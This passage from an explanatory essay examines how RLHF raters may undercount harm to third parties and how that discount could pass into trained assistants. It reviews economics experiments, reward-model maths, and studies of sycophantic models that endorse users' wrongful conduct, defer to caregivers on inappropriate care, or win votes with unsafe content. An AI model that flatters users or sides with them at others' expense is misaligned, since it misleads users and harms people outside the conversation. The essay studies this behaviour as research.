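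Fairness does not explain the choices of the mostly selfish students, who provided 4.9 units when one person paid and 2.9 when 40 people did. But someone who cares only about their own money has no reason to choose any particular number in these games, and some of these students may have answered carelessly.

The published study separated these motives better by observing each person in some games where only the decider benefited and others where only the receiver did. *Insensitivity to group size when benefits for a few are traded off* (2016), the researchers' own summary, reports that when only the decider benefited, about 40% of people were not completely selfish but ignored the size of the group. When only the receiver benefited, the figure was also about 40%, excluding people who were purely selfish or cared only about equality. About 65% ignored group size in at least one of these settings,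 which explains the "up to two thirds" in Goethe University Frankfurt's *One, two, many* (2016). The receiver-only figure of 40% is the better guide for hired raters because they gain nothing themselves.

Payers could lose far more than the beneficiaries gained. In a game with 32 payers, each unit the decider chose gave one token to the decider and one to the receiver, and took one from every payer. Deciders chose 5.6 units on average, so the two beneficiaries gained 11.2 tokens between them and the payers lost 179.2. Even among the people who shared most of their own money with the receiver in simpler games, about a quarter took the maximum from the payers when the costs were large and widely spread.

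### How much 40 people count

To describe the average decider, the 2014 paper adapts a formula that economists use for giving between two people:

$$U = \left( \frac{\alpha}{f(n)}\,\pi_D^{\rho} + \frac{0.5(1-\alpha)}{f(n)}\,\pi_R^{\rho} + \left(1 - \frac{\alpha + 0.5(1-\alpha)}{f(n)}\right)\pi_P^{\rho} \right)^{1/\rho}$$

U is the decider's satisfaction with an outcome, and π_D, π_R and π_P are the final payoffs of the decider, the receiver and each payer. A higher α means the decider cares more about themselves. ρ lies between 0 and 1, and a lower ρ means the decider minds inequality more. The function f(n) sets how much the n payers count. With one payer, f equals 1, so that payer counts as much as the receiver. If every further payer counted just as much, f would rise by the same amount each time. Schumacher and colleagues proved that the formula reproduces the students' average behaviour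 if f rises at first and then levels off, so that f(3), f(6) and f(40) are about equal.

The formula also gives a rough figure for the weight of the payers. Let w(n) be the weight of all n payers together, relative to the weight of the one receiver. If the decider gains nothing, the choice that maximises U satisfies

$$w(n) = \frac{b}{c}\left(\frac{\pi_P}{\pi_R}\right)^{1-\rho}$$

With 40 payers and b = c = 1, the average choice of 3.40 units left the receiver with 8.4 tokens and each payer with 11.6. Since ρ is between 0 and 1, w(40) must be between 1 and 1.38. The 40 payers together therefore had at most 1.4 times the receiver's weight, and each payer had about 3% of it. With three payers, the same calculation gives each payer between 33% and 47% of the receiver's weight. These figures are based on average choices, and individual students chose very differently, so there may be few students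 whose own weights were close to these.

Someone who overlooks thinly spread costs can be both kind and wasteful. As one application, Schumacher and colleagues discuss a doctor who wouldn't recommend an expensive, inessential treatment if the patient had to pay, but would if an insurer paid, because the cost would then fall on thousands of other customers. Like a rater, the doctor judges what is good for the one person asking, though doctors may also earn a fee for the treatment.

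Other experiments have found that people respond more to the number of people affected. James Andreoni asked each participant to give money to groups of several sizes. He estimated that the value givers placed on a gift rose in proportion to the number of recipients raised to the power of 0.68, so 40 people who receive €1 each count for as much as one person who receives about €12. That is well below the €40 total, but far above what the Munich results would suggest. Andreoni's givers may have responded to group size because they saw several sizes.

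In *On the scope of externalities in experimental markets*, Valero, Weber and Bartling compared harm to one person with harm spread over many. Their laboratory markets followed the design of *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, in which trades can harm someone outside the market. Spreading the harm only slightly affected how willing traders were to avoid it, so the tendency to disregard spread-out harm seems to depend a good deal on the setting.

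### Paying to save birds

Economists who asked the public to put a price on nature found a related problem called scope insensitivity, in which people's valuations hardly respond to the amount of good or harm at stake. *Scope Insensitivity* retells the classic example, in which William Desvousges and colleagues asked three groups what they would pay to save migrating birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. The groups offered $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. In a similar study, residents of four western American states would pay only 28% more to protect all 57 of their states' wilderness areas than to protect one.

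Daniel Kahneman, Ilana Ritov and David Schkade proposed that people value a group by picturing a prototype, such as one exhausted bird, and reacting to that picture, with little adjustment for the number in the group. Schumacher and colleagues offer the same explanation for how people played their game, since it is easier to imagine being one payer than to imagine being each of 32.

Critics have reasons to doubt that the bird study shows what people value. Exxon paid for it while preparing for litigation over damage from the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill. Each group saw only one number, and people usually respond more to quantity when they see both options side by side. It is also unclear how much more people should pay to save more birds, because a household that would pay $80 for 2,000 birds can't pay $8,000 for 200,000. Raters have no such budget, so they would not have this reason to ignore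 numbers.

Results about human lives are no more settled. Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1997) reported in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* that people saw more benefit in saving a fixed number of lives when fewer lives were at risk. In *Numbing or sensitization?*, Ziano and colleagues (2021) tried three times to repeat that paper's first study and found the opposite each time.

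Researchers have also studied how the number of victims affects judgements of wrongdoing, which are closer to a rater's task. Kellogg School of Management's *The ‘scope-severity paradox’* (2010) describes a study in which Loran Nordgren and Mary-Hunter Morris McDonnell reported that people judged a crime less severe, and recommended less punishment, when it had more victims. One comparison used a crime with either three victims or 30, and a photograph of one victim raised the recommended punishment for the larger crime. The study's abstract, quoted in *Scope insensitivity in juries*, also reports the pattern in ten years of real jury verdicts, but lawsuits with many victims differ from those with few in other ways too.

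In preregistered research, Rottman and Young (2019) found that people clearly distinguished large harms from small ones when they judged wrongness. The study varied how much of a harmful act was done, not how many people it harmed, so the result does not contradict evidence that people are insensitive to the number of victims. But it suggests that a rater who knows how serious a harm is will take that into account.

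The order and wording of questions also affect how people judge harm. Geiser (2022) asked people to sentence pairs of offenders, such as one drunk driver who killed three people and another who killed one. The two sentences differed less when people judged the worse offence first. People were also more likely to choose equal punishment when asked which offender deserved less punishment than when asked which deserved more. Raters of AI responses also judge pairs, and asking them which response is better may reveal less of a difference in harm than asking which is worse.

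### When nobody can point to the victim

A diner who gives up looking for a table is one of many and is unidentified, and either fact might make the harm seem more excusable. Gino, Shu and Bazerman (2010) tested the second possibility in five laboratory studies, reported in *Nameless + harmless = blameless*. Participants, like raters, judged other people's behaviour, and they had no stake in it. They considered the same behaviour more unethical when its victim was identifiable, and also when it happened to turn out badly.

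*Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* (Li, Moore and colleagues, 2025) did not confirm the original result in its main preregistered test. That result would otherwise have been the best evidence for the argument about raters. Max Bazerman worked on both the original research and the replication. In February 2025, he wrote that he had "lost faith in the paper's claims" on Many Co-Authors, a website where Francesca Gino's co-authors report on the data behind their joint papers. He also reported that he never had the raw data for any of the five studies.

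*The Effects of Victim Anonymity on Unethical Behavior* (Yam and Reynolds, 2016) reports three experiments on people's own behavior. Participants withheld more life-saving products from anonymous people than from identifiable ones. They also divided money less fairly with anonymous people and cheated them more. The guilt participants expected to feel statistically accounted for the difference. The experiments tested the effect of anonymity, not of the number of victims.

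In *More Affected = More Neglected* (2011), Sah and Loewenstein varied both how many people received advice and whether the adviser knew who they were. Participants saw a grid with 455 filled dots and advised other people, who could see only a corner of it, how many there were. In the second experiment, 160 students earned more if the people they advised guessed too high. Their average advice was 496 dots when they advised one person whose name and age they knew, and 573 when they advised one unidentified person. Advice to five people averaged about 590, with or without names. Most of the increase came from not knowing who the one person was. Advising five unidentified people instead of one added fewer than 20 dots, although the bad advice could mislead five times as many people.

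Their first experiment, with 171 people from Pittsburgh, included advisers who earned money only if the other person guessed correctly. These advisers gave nearly the same advice whether they knew the person's name (473 dots) or not (481). Knowing the name changed the advice only when advisers could gain by misleading people. Some of this bias may have been unconscious, because advisers who had misled an unidentified person thought their advice was about as good as that of advisers with no conflict of interest, and they still overestimated the dots when the researchers later paid them to be accurate. But both experiments had only about 40 people in each group, like many of the early studies of identified victims that later failed to replicate.

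Personal gain is also central to the "Big Robber" game. Alós-Ferrer, García-Segarra and Ritschel (2022), in *Generous with individuals and selfish to the masses*, let students take up to half the earnings of 16 other people, which could bring the robber about €100. About 56% took the maximum, although they were fairly generous in games with one other person. Bachler, Holzknecht and colleagues (2024), in *From Individual Choices to the 4-Eyes-Principle*, repeated the game with other students, and 68% took the maximum. According to a University of Zurich press release, the same gain is easier to excuse when it comes from many victims because each is harmed less. But a robber also gets 16 times as much by taking half the earnings of 16 people as by taking half of one person's, so greed could explain much of the difference between how students treated groups and individuals. The game is more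 relevant to users who rate advice that benefits them than to hired raters.

### What a rater sees

The best evidence about hired raters still comes from the game in which the decider gains nothing. The published study replicated its main result with new group sizes, and the choices involved small amounts of real money. There is no similar support for the claim that people with nothing to gain judge harm more leniently when they don't know who the victim is.

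Rating differs from the game in ways that could reduce or increase the neglect. The receiver in the game was poor, and many deciders took from the payers for that reason. A user who wants a restaurant table is not usually worse off than the other diners, so raters have less reason to favour the user out of fairness. But some raters are told to put the user first, whereas the students could help whomever they liked.

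Deciders could also choose any amount from 0 to 10, and many picked a middle amount. A rater usually has to choose between two responses, so if they are otherwise close, even a modest tendency to neglect the group could determine which one the rater picks.

The biggest difference is that the students read on their screens what each payer would lose and what the whole group would have left, while a rater has to work out alone whom the advice will affect, how many people that is and how much each of them minds. None of these experiments measures how often people fail to think of such effects at all, because the researchers told participants who stood to gain or lose. That failure could well be the most common of the three causes in ratings.

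## How would a discount on other people's costs reach the trained model?

Whether raters overlook the other diners, dismiss their small losses or count a crowd as one person, they leave out part of the harm, and a single number can describe how much they still count. The third-party weight, λ, is the share of third parties' costs that a rater counts. If a response gives the user a benefit u and costs third parties c in total, the rater scores it as

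$$s = u - \lambda c$$

A rater counts a stranger's dollar as much as the user's if λ = 1 and ignores strangers if λ = 0. Raters don't actually calculate this, and the formula doesn't settle what λ should be, but we can use it to trace how a discount passes from the rater's choice to the assistant's behaviour.

### The restaurant table in dollars

Suppose that, compared with response B's one booking and a waiting list, the five bookings in response A are worth $20 more to the user but cost each of four restaurants $10 and each of twenty other diners $1. (These amounts are invented.) Third parties lose $60, so everyone together is $40 worse off. A rater who gives third parties' losses a weight of λ prefers A when 20 − 60λ is above zero, or when λ is below 1/3. Someone who counts 30% of strangers' losses is hardly callous, but still prefers A, which costs strangers three times what the user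 gains.

If $10 equals one unit of reward, A's reward exceeds B's by 2 − 6λ. The Bradley–Terry formula converts that difference into the share of choices that favor A.

| Rater | Costs counted | A's reward minus B's | Choices of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 | $60 | −4.0 | 2% |
| λ = 1/3 | $20 | 0 | 50% |
| Counts one restaurant and one diner | $11 | 0.9 | 71% |
| λ = 0.1 | $6 | 1.4 | 80% |
| λ = 0 | $0 | 2.0 | 88% |

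The rater in the third row cares fully about one restaurant and one diner but adds nothing for the other 22 parties, much as the deciders in the Munich game hardly responded to extra payers. For this request, the rater's weighting is equivalent to a λ of about 0.18.

The scale determines how consistent the raters are. At $20 per unit, raters with λ = 1 would choose A 12% of the time and raters with λ = 0 would choose it 73% of the time. The tipping point would still be 1/3.

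### Why more ratings do not help

If every rater has a λ of 0.1, between 72 and 88 of every 100 choices a developer collects will usually favour A. With 10,000 choices, the share will almost always be within a percentage point of 80%. Both results are far above the 2% that would favour A if raters gave other people's costs full weight.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, analyse the same problem for a different bias, the possible effect of distressing work on raters' choices. If a condition makes 20% of the ratings favour one response by an extra 15 percentage points, the overall share choosing that response rises by 3 points, however many ratings there are.

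Raters who work under the same conditions may also make similar errors, which makes a large workforce less informative than it looks. In one illustration, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and their errors have a correlation of 0.1 within each group. Together they provide only as much information as 48 independent raters. Nobody has measured this correlation among the people who rate AI responses.

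Checking whether raters agree could make the undercounting worse. Two raters with λ = 0.1 would agree about the restaurant 68% of the time, while a rater with λ = 1 would agree with either of them only 21% of the time. A developer who removed raters for disagreeing with the others might remove the one who counted the restaurants' losses. That rater would look normal on most requests, though, because most don't affect third parties much.

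Raters also differ in how much they weigh other people's costs, and a reward model trained on their pooled choices can rank responses differently than their average λ would. Suppose 60% of raters have λ = 0 and 40% have λ = 1. Their average λ is 0.4, and their average score for A is $4 below B's, but they choose A 54% of the time, so the reward model ranks A first. If the restaurants and diners lost ten times as much, raters would still choose A 53% of the time, because those who object can do no more than choose B every time.

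Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove a general version of this. When ratings depend on information the reward model isn't given, such as who the rater is, the model ranks responses by their average chance of being preferred to the alternatives, a rule voting theorists call the Borda count. This rule can favour a response that most raters slightly prefer over one that matters greatly to a few. In their hypothetical example, a company asks users of a college-admissions chatbot for feedback. Most users come from high-income families and would rather see other content than information about a grant for low-income students. The chatbot then mentions the grant less often, which slightly benefits most users but seriously harms students who need the money.

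### How training can sharpen the preference

The developer next trains the assistant to earn high rewards without drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. In the idealised version of this step, the assistant's final probability of giving response y to prompt x is

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

Here π₀ is the probability before this training, r is the reward, and β is the strength of the penalty for drifting. Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. With only two responses, A and B, training multiplies the odds of A against B by e^(Δ/β), where Δ is A's reward minus B's.

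A weaker penalty (a smaller β) pushes the assistant further towards whichever response the raters favour. Suppose the assistant starts out equally likely to give A or B, and the raters' λ is 0.1. If β is 1, the assistant ends up giving A 80% of the time, exactly as often as the raters choose it. If β is 0.5, the odds of A rise by a factor of e^2.8, or about 16, and the assistant gives A 94% of the time. With the same β, it would give A 86% of the time for raters who count one restaurant and one diner, 98% for raters who count nobody, and 0.03% for raters with λ = 1.

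Training can amplify a slight bias in the ratings. If raters split 53 to 47 between two responses, the difference in reward is about 0.12. With β = 0.1, an assistant that started out equally likely to give either response would give the favoured one 77% of the time.

The result also depends on how often the assistant gives A before training. With λ = 0.1 and β = 0.5, an assistant that starts at 1% would end up at 14%. If it never suggested multiple bookings before, this training would not make it start.

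Research on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users when they are wrong, provides evidence that reward differences have such effects. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) used prompts in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing responses received higher scores on average.

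They then tested best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N responses and the user receives the one with the highest reward. Raising N made the chosen response more likely to agree with the mistake on prompts where agreement earned a higher reward, and less likely on the other prompts.

In the restaurant case, under best-of-N selection, the size of the discount would matter only if it changed which response scored higher. Suppose the model writes A half the time and the developer picks the highest-scoring of four responses. When λ is 0 or 0.3, A scores higher, so the user receives A unless all four responses are B, which works out to A 94% of the time. At λ = 0.4, B scores higher and the user receives B 94% of the time.

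Shapira and colleagues also propose subtracting a penalty from the reward for responses that agree with the user, just large enough to stop training from making agreement more common. With λ = 0.1, a similar penalty for A would be 1.4 units, but this would only return the assistant to its starting odds. To match the reward that fully considerate raters would produce, the penalty would have to be 5.4 units. The developer would also need a way to recognise responses that harm outsiders.

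Real training departs from the formula. Shapira and colleagues assume unlimited data and exact optimisation, but a real reward model has to generalise from limited examples to requests no rater has seen. Their experiments also concern agreement with users, not costs to strangers. They support the claim that the direction of a reward difference predicts which way behaviour will change, but they can't show how large λ is.

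### When the people affected never rate

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish two aims for an AI system. Direct alignment means pursuing goals consistent with the operator's, whatever the effect on others, while social alignment means pursuing society's broader goals and considering the welfare of everyone affected. The two differ because of externalities, which are effects on people who haven't agreed to them and aren't compensated, such as the restaurants' empty tables.

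Under direct alignment, other people count only as far as the operator cares about them. For Korinek and Balwit, the operator is whoever creates, runs and controls the system. With a chatbot, the company and the user share that role, and hired raters make some of the judgements. The raters' λ therefore partly determines how much the assistant learns to care about other people.

Social alignment doesn't require a system to avoid all harm to others, or always to count that harm in full. Korinek and Balwit give the example of two companies whose AI systems compete for customers. Each harms the other, but society accepts competition that is lawful and benefits consumers. They also point out that society often has no settled preference, and that a well-meaning operator who misjudges what society wants could impose a private view on everyone.

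Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, offer a way to calculate who gains and who loses. They describe each response by a list of features, and each person by a matching list of preferences, which say how much that person values each feature. A third list, the model's impact, summarises its behaviour:

$$\psi = \mathbb{E}_z\left[\alpha_z\left(p_z - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right]$$

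Here z is a choice between two responses, α_z is the difference between their features, and p_z is the probability that the model gives the first one. E is the average over all the choices the model faces in use. A person's welfare is the inner product of their preferences and the impact, which is the sum of each preference multiplied by the matching entry in the impact. A model that picks responses at random has an impact of zero.

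In the restaurant example, the two features are the user's certainty of a table and the surplus bookings, and A is one unit higher on each. A unit of certainty is worth $20 to the user and nothing to anyone else. A unit of surplus bookings costs each restaurant $10, each diner $1 and the user nothing. If the assistant gives A 94% of the time, both entries in the impact are about 0.44. Compared with an assistant that chose at random, the user gains $8.85 per request, while each restaurant loses $4.43 and each diner loses $0.44, for a combined loss of $17.71 across the restaurants and diners.

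To combine gains and losses into one measure of social welfare, a designer gives each person a welfare weight, which sets how much that person counts. The weights add up to 1. If all 25 parties have equal weights, B is better. A is better if each outsider's weight is less than a third of the user's, the same threshold as for λ. But the designer chooses the welfare weights, while λ describes how a rater judges.

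In ordinary RLHF, nobody sets these weights openly. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the trained model has the same impact as one that answers each request by drawing a rater at random and copying that rater's choice. The main assumptions are that preferences can be added up feature by feature, as above, and that training requests resemble those in use. The result applies to a model that reproduces the raters' shares, as when β = 1, without further sharpening. People's influence then depends on how much of the rating they do, and restaurant owners who never rate have no influence of their own.

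Their interests can still reach the model through raters who care about them, or who have themselves struggled to find a table. But giving some raters more influence than others won't help if none of them cares enough. The paper also shows that reweighting can only produce reward differences within the range of the raters' own. If every rater's λ is between 0 and 0.3, the difference in favour of A will be between 0.2 and 2 whatever the weights, and the model will give A between 55% and 88% of the time. Reweighting could make the model favour B only if at least one rater had a λ above 1/3.

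A larger sample doesn't fill this gap either. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a model optimised for a random sample of people comes closer to the best model for the whole population as the sample grows, but this guarantee covers only the population sampled. They also propose harm limits, which stop a model from pushing anyone's welfare below a chosen level, but a designer must estimate a person's preferences to set one.

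They define *alignment externalities* as the effects of one person's training data on other people's welfare. One version compares the models trained with and without that person's ratings, and another measures the effect of giving some of those ratings slightly more weight. If a rater with λ = 1 joins nine raters with λ = 0.1, the share of A falls from 80% to 72%. This change saves each restaurant about $0.78 per request and costs the user about $1.57. These are effects of including someone's ratings, whereas the $10 a restaurant loses is an effect of the advice.

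Such calculations can easily leave out the people affected, as the paper's own data show. In one dataset, people chose which of two patients should receive a kidney, and the researchers calculated welfare from the choosers' preferences, not from what happened to the patients. Another dataset came closer to including the people affected, because its 19 participants were stakeholders in a programme that distributes donated food.

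Letting everyone affected rate the responses would not completely solve the problem. Suppose some other advice gave the user $20 and cost each of 24 strangers 50 cents. It would produce a net gain of $8, but if everyone reliably voted for what suited them, the strangers would reject it by 24 votes to one. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that copying randomly chosen people can, in the worst case, lose almost all the attainable welfare, because many people's weak preferences can override a few people's strong ones.

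### Different causes, identical ratings

Raters who choose A 88% of the time might have a λ of zero, might not realise that the advice harms anyone, or might be following an instruction to judge only helpfulness to the user. All three kinds of rater count $0 of the $60, so the formula predicts the same choices for each.

Other percentages are no easier to interpret. A rater who chooses A 80% of the time could know the cost is $60 and count a tenth of it, or believe it is only $6 and count it in full. A group of raters would also choose A 80% of the time if 91% of them followed an instruction to ignore strangers and the other 9% counted the full cost. So would a rater who counted all $60 but mistakenly thought the bookings were worth $74 to the user.

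The difficulty goes beyond this example. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that researchers can't tell from behaviour alone which parts of it come from people's preferences and which from their mistakes, even if they choose the simplest explanation. They have to add assumptions about what counts as a mistake.

If developers know how raters err, however, they can correct for it, and *Human irrationality* (2021) argues that people's errors can even provide extra information about what they want. For example, a developer who knew that raters counted only one restaurant and one diner in full could work out how much the raters cared about each, then add the parties they left out. A developer who didn't know this would infer a λ of 0.18 from the same choices.

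*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) identifies two further obstacles that arise from how developers collect ratings. If two features nearly always occur together, developers can't tell from the ratings which one raters care about. That would happen if the advice that served users best was nearly always the advice that did strangers the most harm. And when users rate responses to their own prompts, different kinds of people may judge different kinds of requests. Users who ask how to be sure of getting a restaurant table may already think multiple bookings are acceptable.

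They recommend that developers vary what raters see instead of relying on whatever ratings accumulate. In the restaurant case, a developer could vary both the question and whether raters see a list of the costs. The table gives the predicted share of choices for A.

| Rater | "Which is more helpful to the user?", with or without the list | "Which is better overall?", without the list | "Which is better overall?", with the list |
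|---|---|---|---|
| Gives strangers no weight | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| Gives strangers full weight but doesn't think of the costs | 88% | 88% | 2% |
| Gives strangers full weight, knows the costs and follows the instruction | 88% | 2% | 2% |

If raters are asked only how helpful a response is to the user, we can't infer anything about λ from their ratings, even if they are given a list of the costs to other people. Widening the question to include effects on other people distinguishes raters who left out those costs because they were following the instruction from those who left them out for other reasons. Adding the list then distinguishes raters who hadn't thought of the costs from those who give strangers no weight.

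Real raters would fall somewhere between these types, and the list itself could affect their answers. A rater who sees the restaurants' losses in dollars may conclude that the developer wants them counted, and choose B for that reason. Small and colleagues had a similar worry about their lesson on identifiable victims.

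## What do ratings of AI responses show so far?

Existing ratings offer some evidence on whether raters favour responses that serve the user at someone else's expense. The most direct evidence comes from people who asked an AI model about a quarrel with someone outside the conversation.

### Taking the user's side in a quarrel

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, an article in *Science*, first measured how often 11 AI models endorse what a user has done or plans to do. On average the models did so 49% more often than people. The researchers used three sets of prompts:

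- 3,027 requests for advice on personal and social matters. Models endorsed the user's conduct 48% more often than people who answered the same questions.
- 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they are in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues picked posts whose authors the forum had judged to be in the wrong. Models still endorsed the author's conduct in 51% of cases.
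- 6,560 statements describing a potentially harmful act, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a piece of work. Models endorsed the act in 47% of cases.

Three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States then tested how such endorsement affects users. In the first two, 1,605 people imagined being the user in one of four disputes from the Reddit forum. Each read a single reply that either endorsed the user's conduct or agreed with the forum that it was wrong. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight turns with a model that either endorsed their conduct or disapproved of it. The table shows how much higher or lower the average rating was among people who received an endorsement.

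| What participants rated, from 1 to 7 | Imagined dispute, first experiment | Imagined dispute, second experiment | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far they were in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the conflict | −28% | −21% | −10% |

Participants also rated the endorsing responses 9–15% higher in quality. The first experiment varied how warm the response sounded, and the second varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it. Neither change significantly affected the judgements in the table. In exploratory analyses, endorsing responses mentioned the other person's perspective less often. When participants wrote to the other person, 50% of those who had received an endorsement apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest.

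Training a model on these quality ratings would reward it for siding with users against people who can't reply. But the experiments don't show that raters neglect statistical victims, such as the diners who find no table, because the absent party was a particular person in the story or, in the third experiment, in the participant's own life. The participants were also the users, or imagined that they were, so they may have rated a response highly because it flattered them, a motive that a hired rater doesn't have.

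The forum's verdicts suggest that people with no stake in a dispute can give the absent party a good deal of weight. Reddit readers saw only the poster's side of each story and still decided against the poster. Because the researchers selected posts with this verdict, the posts can't show how often readers side with the absent party, only that they sometimes do. The findings about the models also held when Cheng and colleagues used crowd workers' judgements as the standard instead of the forum's.

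The experiments also had no neutral response for comparison, so participants may have been marking down criticism more than rewarding endorsement. Cheng and colleagues had found that people often took replies meant to be neutral as implied approval.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, compared an AI that affirmed users with a neutral one that presented several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing, and a challenging one that questioned users' views. After short conversations with all three, 54.6% of 500 people most wanted to continue with the AI that affirmed them. They were especially likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

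In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, the affirming AI did less harm than the *Science* article might suggest. After one conversation about a conflict, people who had talked to the affirming AI blamed the other party no more than people who had talked to the neutral AI, and were no less willing to consider that person's perspective. Part of the difference Cheng and colleagues found may therefore be because criticism makes people more willing to repair a conflict. But the two studies measured different things, and in a three-week study Ibrahim and colleagues found that the affirming AI's advice was more self-focused and less considerate of others.

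### Do hired raters reward agreement too?

If self-interest explains these results, users should reward agreement more than hired raters do. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) partly tests this. The researchers, at Meta, had an AI judge grade how far responses in three public datasets went along with the user's claims. They then took the share of pairs in which raters preferred the more agreeable response and subtracted the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

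| Dataset | Who rated | All claims | Invalid claims about morality or relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website that compares models | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| HH-RLHF, from Anthropic | Crowd workers playing the user | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Community Alignment | Hired raters in five countries | +1.5 | −2.3 |

Overall, the preference for agreement was modest, and in all three datasets the two responses were most often equally agreeable. But when users were wrong about a moral or personal matter, Arena's voters favoured agreement far more than the hired raters did. The gap also grew with the stakes on Arena, from 7.8 points for low-stakes claims to 16.3 for high-stakes ones, but shrank in HH-RLHF, from 12.5 to 2.9.

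This fits the idea that users' own interests affect their ratings, but the datasets differ in other ways. Arena usually pairs responses from two different models, while a single model wrote all the responses to each Community Alignment prompt. About 70% of the Community Alignment pairs were equally agreeable. Community Alignment's guidelines, reproduced in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), told raters to rely "solely" on their own opinions and to rank responses by their personal preferences, values and interests, so its low figures did not come from telling raters to think of others.

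Raters may also like a sympathetic tone without wanting the assistant to take the user's side. *ELEPHANT* (2025) compares preferred and rejected responses to 1,404 requests for personal advice. The preferred ones contained more emotional validation and more indirect language but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the situation.

Agreement is only a rough proxy for harm to third parties, because an assistant can agree with a user without harming anyone. It can also harm others without endorsing a claim or flattering the user, as it does when it advises someone to book five restaurants.

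### Which values do preference datasets reward?

In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) looked for a wider range of values in preference data. They labelled 6,501 examples from HH-RLHF by the main value each one expressed. About 68% concerned practical information or general knowledge. The least common category was justice and the rights of people and animals, at 3%.

The audit mostly counted what conversations were about, and people ask chatbots for information more often than they ask about justice. These figures therefore do not show that raters care little about justice. When a trained classifier sorted the whole dataset, justice and rights made up 1.76% of the examples raters had chosen and the same share of those they had rejected.

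In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) distinguish what a dataset contains from what its raters reward. For each of seven datasets, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to find recurring differences between paired responses. A language model described each difference in words, and the researchers calculated how it affected a response's chance of being preferred, after adjusting for length.

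They call the differences that occur in the data its measurable preferences, and those that predict raters' choices its expressed preferences. If paired responses rarely differ in their effects on outsiders, even careful ratings can't show how much raters care about outsiders. Community Alignment's responses differ in content and values because the model was instructed to produce diverse ones. In PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values and controversial topics, responses differ more in tone and in whether the model engages with the question.

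In Community Alignment, emphasising sustainability and eco-friendly options lowered a response's chance of winning by 34 percentage points. Raters were probably rejecting a digression rather than discounting environmental damage, a typical diffuse harm. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability wasn't relevant to the users' requests, and 75% of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. A reward model trained on these ratings could still learn to mark down environmental concerns, even for requests where they matter.

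On Chatbot Arena, refusing had the strongest effect, lowering a response's chance of winning by 31 points. In the pairs that showed this most clearly, one response justifiably refused a toxic request and the other often contained unsafe content. Voters overwhelmingly chose the less safe response. In HH-RLHF, by contrast, complying with violent or illegal requests lowered a response's chance of winning by 14 points.

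Movva and colleagues showed that such votes affect what a reward model learns. A model trained on the original Arena votes picked the right response in 8.9% of cases on a safety test, well below the 25% expected from guessing. After the researchers reversed 1,000 of the votes against refusals, the figure rose to 46.2%, with no significant loss on other tests. This supports the claim that a reward model learns the bias in its ratings, although some of the unsafe content, such as sexual roleplay, may not have harmed any third party.

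### An update that users liked

Users' approval can also mislead a company deciding whether to release a model, as it did with the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. OpenAI reports that its automated evaluations generally looked good and that the small number of users who tried the new model liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI did not yet have an evaluation for sycophancy and released the update because of users' positive signals.

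In an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That may protect users from flattery they would later regret, but it doesn't protect anyone else. A user could be satisfied for years with an assistant that reliably finds them restaurant tables in ways that hurt other diners. The safety tests that could block a release wouldn't have caught such advice either, because they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users.

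Users of Anthropic's Claude also seem to approve of some conversations that may harm them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports a higher share of positive ratings for conversations that could disempower users, for example by distorting their beliefs. Each rating covers a whole conversation, so it can't show how the same person would have rated a different response.

Ratings may not be the main source of sycophancy, however. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy tests on three open models after each stage of training. After fine-tuning on example answers, each model already scored at least 92% as high as it would after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

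These models have 3 to 8 billion parameters, and large commercial assistants may develop differently. The example answers could also have come from older models shaped by human ratings. Even so, an assistant that learned to please users from example answers may keep doing so after a developer corrects the ratings.

Models also defer to users when someone else will bear the consequences. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (2026) presents 450 cases in which a caregiver consults a model about an elderly patient, a child or an animal. Models were much more likely to switch to recommending inappropriate care when the caregiver preferred it. In matched comparisons, the effect was about the same overall whether the patient or the caregiver expressed the preference. An assistant that gave little separate weight to the patient's interests would behave this way, but the study doesn't trace the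 behaviour to ratings. Each case also concerned a particular individual, so the models can't have deferred because those at risk were only statistics.

### Do raters have an opinion to record?

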